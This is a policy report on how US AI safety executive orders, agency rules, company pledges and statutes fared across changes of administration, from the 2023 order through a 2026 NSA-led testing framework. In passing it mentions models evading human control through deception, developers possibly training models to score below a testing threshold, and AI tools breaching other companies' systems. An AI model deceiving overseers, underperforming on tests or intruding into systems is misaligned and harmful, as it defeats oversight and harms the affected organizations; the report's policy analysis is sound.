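# How well executive orders, voluntary pledges and statutes on AI safety have survived political change

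## How each kind of policy is made and undone

AI safety policy is the set of rules and promises that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Since 2023, US policymakers and companies have used five instruments: executive orders, agency rules, voluntary commitments, federal statutes and state statutes. The procedure for removing each one tends to match the procedure for adopting it, so if one person can adopt a policy alone, one person can usually remove it alone. This affects how long policies last, because the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and control of the Senate will change in January 2027. A policy's durability is how long it keeps its practical effect, which can end before anyone repeals the text or continue after the repeal.

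Interest in all five instruments grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI safety advocates, a loose group of researchers, nonprofit organizations and industry staff, worry about severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them thought the technology was improving faster than Congress usually legislates, so they asked for executive orders and voluntary pledges, which a president or a company could make within months. They also asked for statutes, which bind developers more firmly, and turned to state legislatures as bills in Congress stalled. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how governments write AI policy, describes a dilemma for such campaigns. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. An order that a successor can easily revise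 is less likely than a statute to entrench such measures.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Usual time | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Days to months | A later president, by signing a new order; Congress, by statute; a court |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, under a statute | One to several years | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress and the president, by resolution or statute; a court |
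| Voluntary commitment | A company | Days to months | The company, by announcement or by quietly stopping |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Months to years; most bills fail | A later Congress and president, by a new statute; a court |
| State statute | A state legislature and governor | Months, often within one session | A later legislature and governor; a court; Congress, by preemption |

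### Executive orders

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. The usual drafting procedure comes from an order President Kennedy signed in 1962. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, circulates a draft among the agencies, often for three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality, and the president signs it. A White House faces no penalty for skipping these steps, and some have skipped them for important orders.

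An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it immediately, for any reason and without consulting Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a minor labor policy that was reversed three times in 17 years. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of an inauguration, and the first two each lasted eight years, which suggests that orders are at risk mostly when the presidency changes party.

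Congress can revoke an executive order that rests on power it delegated to the president, but it seldom has reason to try, because a president who supports the order will veto the bill and one who opposes it can revoke the order without Congress. Congress's powers to refuse funding for the work an order calls for and to write the order's terms into a statute matter more. Richards notes that it did the latter with sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to lift those sanctions then has to follow the steps in the statute.

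Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, by the law firm Wiley (2025), described the fate of many efforts begun under the order as uncertain. Signing an order also does not guarantee that it will be carried out. In his first week as president, Obama signed an order to close the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open 15 years later.

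### Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

An agency rule can bind companies directly, but it takes much longer to make. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. This "notice and comment" process commonly takes a year or more. Most rules must then wait at least 30 days before they take effect, and major rules at least 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021). Rules most often count as major because they have a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more. An agency that can show good cause may skip the first round of comments and issue a binding "interim final rule" at once.

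An agency has to go through the same process again to repeal a final rule. A new president can order the agency to start, but the agency must still propose the repeal, consider comments and give reasons. Opponents can then sue, and a court can set aside the repeal, as it can the original rule, if the agency broke the required procedure, exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily. The Supreme Court did this in 1983, when it ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars.

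The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to undo agency rules. An agency must send each final rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Members then have 60 working days of Congress to introduce a resolution of disapproval. If a Senate committee has not released the resolution after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can remove it from the committee. Senators cannot block the final vote by prolonging debate, so a simple majority is enough to pass it. The House has no such fast track, so its majority party has to schedule the vote. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is treated as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute allows it, and courts have barely begun to interpret that phrase. Each resolution must disapprove a single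 rule in full, and the Act does not cover executive orders or proposed rules.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions overturning their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act procedure works mainly after the White House changes parties. If Congress adjourns before a rule's 60-day review period ends, the full period restarts in the next session. In the last transition, this "lookback" window opened on August 16, 2024, which exposed about five months of Biden administration rules to the new Congress.

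Congress canceled one rule under the Congressional Review Act in the Act's first 20 years, then 16 in President Trump's first term and three in 2021. Ballotpedia (2025) counted 22 more in 2025, bringing the total to 42, of which Trump had signed 38. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, examined the 2025 group in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Thirteen of the 22 fell within the ordinary window for cancellation. The other nine were actions that agencies had never submitted to Congress because they did not regard them as rules. Six of these were land management plans, the oldest from 2022. Republicans in Congress asked the GAO whether the plans were rules, and when it said they were, that answer opened the window for canceling them. The other three were permissions for California to set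 its own vehicle standards, which Congress canceled although both the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure said the Act did not cover them. Revesz, who was defending his own administration's record, considers this unlawful. Whether or not he is right, Congress can now in practice cancel an agency action years after it was taken. The practice continued on December 3, 2026, when the Senate voted 51–46 to disapprove a federal decision on California's pollution standards for ships in port, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026).

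An administration can partly protect its rules by finishing them early. The Biden administration finished its most important rules before the window opened, and Congress did not cancel them under the Act, though a new rulemaking could still undo them. Courts had ordered agencies to finish five of the 13 rules in the ordinary window by a late deadline, after groups that wanted the rules sued. Those groups won in court but ended up worse off, because they lost the rules and, as The Regulatory Review points out, the agencies are now barred from issuing close substitutes.

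### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Executives can approve one in days, and no procedure governs its withdrawal. The company can publish a new version with weaker wording or stop doing what it promised. Consumer protection law may apply if a company misleads its customers, but no regulator enforces the promise itself. The pressure to comply comes mostly from the risk to the company's reputation, and it works only when outsiders can see whether the company is complying. A change of administration weakens that pressure further if the new officials do not care about a pledge their predecessors collected.

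### Federal statutes

A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form, then receive the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to override a veto. The hardest obstacle is usually the filibuster, which lets a Senate minority keep debate on a bill from ending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators file a motion to end debate, the Senate usually votes two days later, and the motion needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. A permitting bill cleared this obstacle by 65–31 in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Waives Its Deficit Rule for the Permitting Bill* (2026). Two weeks later, 51 senators voted to disapprove the California decision, which would not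 have been enough to pass an ordinary bill against the same opposition.

The 60-vote threshold also protects existing statutes, because repealing one takes another bill. Opponents of a law therefore look for other routes, such as cutting its funding or attaching an amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass. The main exception to the filibuster is budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* explains that the Senate limits debate on such a bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The Byrd rule, however, bars provisions extraneous to the budget. If a senator's objection to a provision succeeds, the Senate drops it and proceeds with the rest of the bill. A narrow majority can therefore cut an agency's funding far more easily than it can change what the law requires of private companies.

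Some statutes include a sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. The clause can win over hesitant legislators, but inaction then ends the law instead of preserving it, so supporters need 60 votes in the Senate to renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

Senators can change the filibuster with 51 votes. In the summer of 2026, Trump was pressing Republicans to abolish it to pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. They are divided over what to do with the filibuster, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). They can lose five of their own votes and still abolish it, and at least four members of their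 caucus publicly oppose abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Even without the filibuster, Trump could veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats would be 11 Senate votes short of an override. He could also veto resolutions under the Congressional Review Act to overturn his agencies' rules. Until then, a new federal AI statute, or the repeal of an old one, will almost certainly need support from both parties.

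### State statutes and preemption

Most state legislatures pass ordinary bills by simple majority, and a bill can go from introduction to the governor's signature within a few months. This helps explain why the number of state AI laws of all kinds rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, in figures that Gaikwad and colleagues cite. The next legislature can amend or repeal a law just as quickly, even without a change of party, since the same legislators may respond to lobbying, a governor's objections or early complaints about cost.

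State laws can also be preempted, meaning displaced by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme. Congress can pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. An agency rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that power, but an executive order with no statute behind it cannot. A preempted law stays on the books but can't be enforced. Congress had not preempted state AI laws as of November 2026. A bill to do so would need 60 Senate votes or a form that survives the Byrd rule, so the filibuster makes it harder to preempt state AI laws as well as to pass federal ones.

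### Four ways a policy weakens

A policy can lose its effect without being repealed. Suppose a state passes a law requiring every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) to publish safety test results four times a year. The law sets fines of up to $10 million and creates a state office that will start checking the reports in January.

In its next session the legislature moves the start date back a year. This is deferral, which leaves the duty unchanged but delays when anyone has to meet it. The legislature then reduces the reports to one a year, exempts all but the three largest developers and cuts the maximum fine to $1 million. This is dilution, which narrows duties, coverage or penalties but leaves the law in place. When the start date arrives, a new governor leaves the office without staff. Companies send in thin reports or none, and no one follows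 up. This is non-enforcement. Two years later the legislature repeals the law. Only this last step is a reversal, the formal end of a policy, and it changes almost nothing in practice. In a history based on repeals alone, the law would appear to have lasted several years, although it never worked as intended. A law's effects can also outlast its repeal. If a neighboring state has copied the original law, developers may go on publishing full results.

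Non-enforcement is the hardest of the four to detect because it leaves no record of a vote or signature. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that used public records and could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have implemented some of the others without reporting it publicly, so the true share could be higher.

### Three questions for comparing cases

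Asking the same three questions of each policy makes it possible to compare a pledge with a statute. The first is how long adoption took, from the first public proposal to the final signature or announcement. For an order or pledge that officials drafted in private, the starting date is partly a guess. The second is how long the policy lasted before its first serious weakening, meaning the first reversal, dilution, deferral or period of non-enforcement that removed or suspended a central duty. Technical corrections and delays of a few weeks do not count. The third is which functions still operate, since a single policy may set up an office, require reports and provide for fines, and these can end at different times.

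Answers to the second question are tentative for recent policies. A law that took effect in 2026 and is still intact that December has lasted less than a year and may not have been through a change of party control. Its record so far gives only a weak lower bound on its durability.

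## The 2023 US executive order on AI and what outlived it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence," on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025. The White House had disclosed that it was preparing an order only about 100 days before Biden signed it, when it announced the first company safety pledges in July 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects from weapons risks to workers' rights and privacy. Most of it assigns tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidance or studying a risk by a deadline. Only a few provisions led to duties for private companies.

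The revocation surprised few people, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it. Trump used Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order as item (ggg) on the list (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, note). Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It required his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order, and to have agencies suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new administration's goals. The parts of the 2023 order therefore had different outcomes at different times, and the last major one remained in force until June 2026.

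### The reporting duty

The order's firmest requirement for developers was to report. It applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

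Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run particular tests or give the government power to stop a release.

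Because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, the order used computing power as a provisional trigger, and the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. A real training run would take considerably longer because its chips work well below full speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that size could reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed.

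Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the legal authority to impose this duty. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward military needs. One section lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

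Critics objected that Biden was using the Act, which Congress had written to secure military supplies, to supervise a commercial technology. The Commerce Department answered in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment already used AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies could build them, how reliable and secure the models were, and what adversaries might do with them. The Act's wording on information is broad enough to make this argument plausible, but the reporting duty ended before any court ruled on the argument.

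### Why the reporting rule was never finished

On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposed rule that would have made reporting a regular duty. Companies would have had to notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or computing cluster above set thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

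The proposed duty was light. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. It noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." The rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. By most estimates, the first model to pass the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

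The rule failed largely because of timing. Commerce took more than ten months to publish a proposal, and the comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between then and the inauguration. Trump then revoked the order, which removed the instruction to write one. Since a proposed rule has no legal force, the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

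Commerce kept its power to collect information after Biden's order was revoked, because it held that power through a 2012 order on the Defense Production Act. It could have removed the references to Biden's order and finished the rule, but the new administration chose not to.

The rule might not have survived even if Commerce had finished it that autumn. The Congressional Review Act's lookback window had opened 26 days before Commerce published its proposal, and Republicans won the House, the Senate and the presidency, so they could have canceled a final rule and barred close substitutes. Because the rule was never finalized, no such bar applies, and a later administration can propose the same text again. To avoid the window, Commerce would have had to finalize the rule within 291 days of the order, which is faster than most agencies manage.

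The order also told Commerce to propose a second reporting rule, which would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Commerce proposed it in January 2024 but had not finished that rule either when Biden left office. The rule built on an order about foreign hackers that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, and that Biden had kept.

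### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST. The institute took on much of the testing work the order had assigned to NIST, though the order did not mention it by name. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They were voluntary, did not require the government to publish its results, and did not include the other leading developers.

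In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law by the end of the year. Congress did not, so the institute had no statutory basis when the new administration took office. Its director left in February 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," and changed its mission. The center was to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and oppose what Lutnick considered burdensome regulation abroad. It remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

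The government still tests AI models before release, but the center that began this work has lost some of its authority. Testing continued after the center was renamed, and in May 2026 Commerce extended it through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. A month later, the White House issued a directive limiting the center's role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that CAISI had by then become the government's main AI testing unit and that it shared information with the public about what models could do. An executive order of the same month gave the central decisions on testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which works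 mostly in secret.

### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

The order also told the White House budget office to set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The office issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems. For systems that could affect people's safety or rights, such as one that helps decide on benefits, agencies had to test the system, assess its effects and monitor it. They had to stop using any such system that did not meet these requirements by December 1, 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

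Executive Order 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise the memorandum. The replacement, M-25-21, came out in April 2025 and kept the basic structure, more than the administration's criticism of Biden's policies might suggest. Agencies still have chief AI officers and inventories, and still have to test and monitor the riskiest systems, now under the single label "high-impact AI." M-25-21 dropped specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination, and to let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable. It also gave agencies another year to put the minimum practices in place.

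Part of the reason is that the structure predates Biden. In December 2020 Trump ordered agencies to compile AI inventories, and Congress passed a law requiring the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The office therefore could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. In June 2026 Trump asked for similar rules for national security systems, which his administration's own version, M-25-21, does not cover. He asked that they be consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate.

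### The NIST guidance

NIST had 270 days to produce several documents on AI risk. On the last day, July 26, 2024, it released guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing such models securely. It also released a draft on how developers could prevent the misuse of dual-use models, followed by a second draft in January 2025.

Trump's revocation did not withdraw any of these. They are voluntary, so companies that found them useful could keep following them without anyone enforcing them. They extend the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 under a 2020 statute. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. It also called for more government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. NIST's work has therefore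 been among the order's most durable results, though companies are free to ignore the guidance, so it may last for years without changing what they do.

### The national security memorandum

The 2023 order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate document, National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The memorandum encouraged agencies to adopt AI quickly but set limits. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, including removing human control from decisions about nuclear weapons. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for voluntary safety testing of private companies' models.

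A presidential memorandum is as easy to revoke as an executive order, but this one outlasted the order that called for it by more than 16 months, until Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the old memorandum "and associated guidance," which appears to include the list of prohibited uses. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. It keeps requirements that AI systems be reliable and controllable, that commanders remain accountable for how they use them, and that agencies not use AI for unlawful surveillance. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

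The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the Biden memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disagreed in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. It pointed out that the old memorandum had stressed human rights, civil rights and privacy, while the new one gives agencies little information on how to protect them. The new memorandum's text supports EPIC on this point, because its commitments to civil liberties are general while its instructions on buying and deploying AI come with deadlines. More detail may exist in the policies that agencies had to write afterward, or in a classified annex.

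### The chip export rule

The Commerce Department's "AI Diffusion" rule also used the order's computing threshold, but it rested on export control law. Commerce published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could import advanced AI chips with few limits. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that most other countries faced caps, which could rise if buyers met security and reporting standards or their governments reached an understanding with the United States. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not import advanced chips. The rule was also the first to restrict exports of model weights, and it covered models based on their training compute.

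Nvidia and other companies objected strongly. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to apply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule then remained on the books, unenforced, for at least ten months. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulation. The department's published agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of Biden's rule and replacing it with a more streamlined one. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration. People who had seen a draft of the replacement told her that it, too, seemed burdensome.

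### What explains which parts survived

Why some parts of the order lasted matters to advocates who want the next one to last longer. Plausible explanations are that agencies had finished the work, that staff were in place to continue it, or that the industry wanted it. The table also includes the AI Safety and Security Board, which the order told the Department of Homeland Security to create. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. When Trump took office, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, and the board ended as a result.

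| Part | Finished by January 2025? | Staff | Industry's view | Binding on companies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | No | Existing survey office | Divided | Yes | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute | In operation | Its own | In favor | No | Rewritten |
| Testing agreements | In operation | The institute's | In favor | No | Kept and extended |
| Agency-use rules | Yes | AI officers in each agency | Little at stake | No | Rewritten |
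| NIST guidance | Mostly | NIST's | In favor | No | Kept |
| National security memorandum | Yes | Existing agency staff | Mixed | No | Rewritten after 19 months |
| Chip export rule | Yes | Existing licensing office | Opposed | Yes | Ended |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Yes | Few | In favor | No | Ended |

Finishing the work helped it survive but did not guarantee it. The unfinished reporting rule did not survive, while the NIST guidance, which was largely finished, did. But the chip rule was complete and had been published as binding law, and the new administration stopped it within four months. Staffing explains even less about what survived. Nearly every part of the order had people to run it, including the two parts meant to impose binding duties on companies, neither of which survived. The offices that handled those duties had existed long before Biden's order.

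Industry support better matches which measures survived. Companies favored the testing agreements and the NIST guidance, which survived, and opposed the chip rule, which did not. The board is the exception, because it did not survive even though some of the most powerful people in the industry sat on it. Losing it probably mattered little to them, because they had other ways to reach the White House.

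Both parts of the order that placed binding duties on companies ended, while most of the parts that were voluntary or applied only to the government continued in some form. Companies tend to oppose binding duties, so with only eight cases it isn't possible to separate the effect of those duties from that of industry support. A statute also helped in at least one case by requiring the budget office to issue some guidance on agencies' use of AI, whoever was president. The administration continued testing partly because officials came to see advanced models as a security problem, a change in priorities that no one designing the 2023 order could have counted on.

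### The order of June 2, 2026

That change became visible in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations. The White House's cyber office met with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that officials were considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

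The order Trump signed on June 2 was milder. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to strengthen the defenses of government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find. Its third section covers testing. The government develops a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defenses.

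The 30 days therefore come before the first release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reported in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that industry representatives had argued the longer window would slow product releases. BGR, a lobbying firm, also lists the change in the access window among the notable differences from the draft in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

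The Congressional Research Service found some of the 2026 order's tasks similar to those in the 2023 order. The most obvious difference is that the 2023 order required developers to report, whereas the 2026 order makes testing voluntary and states that its testing section does not authorize any mandatory license or approval. Neither order let the government block a release. The 2026 order goes further in requesting access to the model itself, since the 2023 order required only information and the results of companies' own tests. Its closest predecessor is therefore the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements, more than the 2023 reporting requirement. The administration can also pressure companies in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests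 that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the 2026 order.

The 2026 order is also narrower. The 2023 duty covered biological weapons, influence operations and self-replication as well as hacking, and it applied to training plans and large computing clusters months before a model existed. The new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and access begins shortly before release. One advantage of the new trigger is that a test of what a model can do will catch small but dangerous models that a computing threshold would miss, and will leave out large ones that pose little risk. But developers now have to ask the NSA whether a model is covered, which they could work out from public numbers under the 2023 order.

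Both arrangements keep companies' information confidential. In 2023 the order and the proposed rule were public, so anyone could see what companies had to report and when, but in 2026 the government has kept many of the rules themselves secret.

### The unpublished testing framework

Agencies had until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests measure models' hacking capabilities, but the official did not detail the metrics or how the government would report results. The announcement came days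 after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the administration did not plan to release it and would show the details only to participating companies. Participants discussed open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but the sources did not explain what they decided. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details, and says the leaked parts do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models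 remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. The case is weaker for keeping secret the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner and how long the government keeps access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance assess the models, that agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but these centers already have secure facilities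 and government contracts.

Secrecy also makes the framework's durability hard to judge. Trump revoked the 2023 order publicly, and lawyers could list the parts now in doubt. But if a developer stopped giving the NSA access to its models, or the NSA raised the threshold until no model qualified, the public might not find out.

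## Safety pledges that companies made to governments

Like the NSA's testing framework, three sets of safety pledges that leading AI companies have made to governments since 2023 depend on voluntary participation. The Biden White House collected the first set in July 2023, the British and South Korean governments collected another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and President Trump signed the latest with six companies on September 29, 2026. The evidence on whether companies kept these pledges is more informative than the fact that no government has canceled them, though that fact may make them look more durable than the 2023 executive order.

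| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | July 21, 2023 | May 21, 2024 | September 29, 2026 |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test models for dangerous abilities, share information on risks, protect model weights, mark AI-generated content | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | Set up four layers of controls and checks |
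| Deadlines | None | February 2025 | None at first; later December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 |
| End date | When regulations on the same issues take effect | None | None |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Administration officials met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on May 4, 2023. Eleven weeks later, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made similar ones that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

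The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for risks such as biological weapons and hacking, and to share information about dangers with governments and one another. They pledged to protect unreleased model weights, including from their own employees, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to major problems such as cancer and climate change.

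The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so that it also covered the next models from companies behind the leaders.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A September 2023 White House fact sheet, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, similarly described the pledges as steps companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation. The commitments do not specify whose regulations count, so a company could now argue that a state law or the European Union's AI Act has already ended some of its promises.

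The pledges were made by companies, so Trump could not cancel them himself as he did Biden's AI order. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pledges were not undone when the order was. Each of the 16 companies would have had to decide separately to withdraw, and one that did so publicly would have attracted criticism and gained little, since no one was enforcing the pledges.

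In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. After press coverage, Anthropic said it still stood by them and would make clearer on its site how it was meeting them. Pressure from a small outside group had been enough to make a company reaffirm a promise to an administration that had left office. But the group could see only the website and could not check what the company was doing internally.

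### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what it had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Chance alone would produce agreement on roughly half of such scores, so many of these judgments were hard. The researchers attribute the difficulty mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and differences in how much detail companies published.

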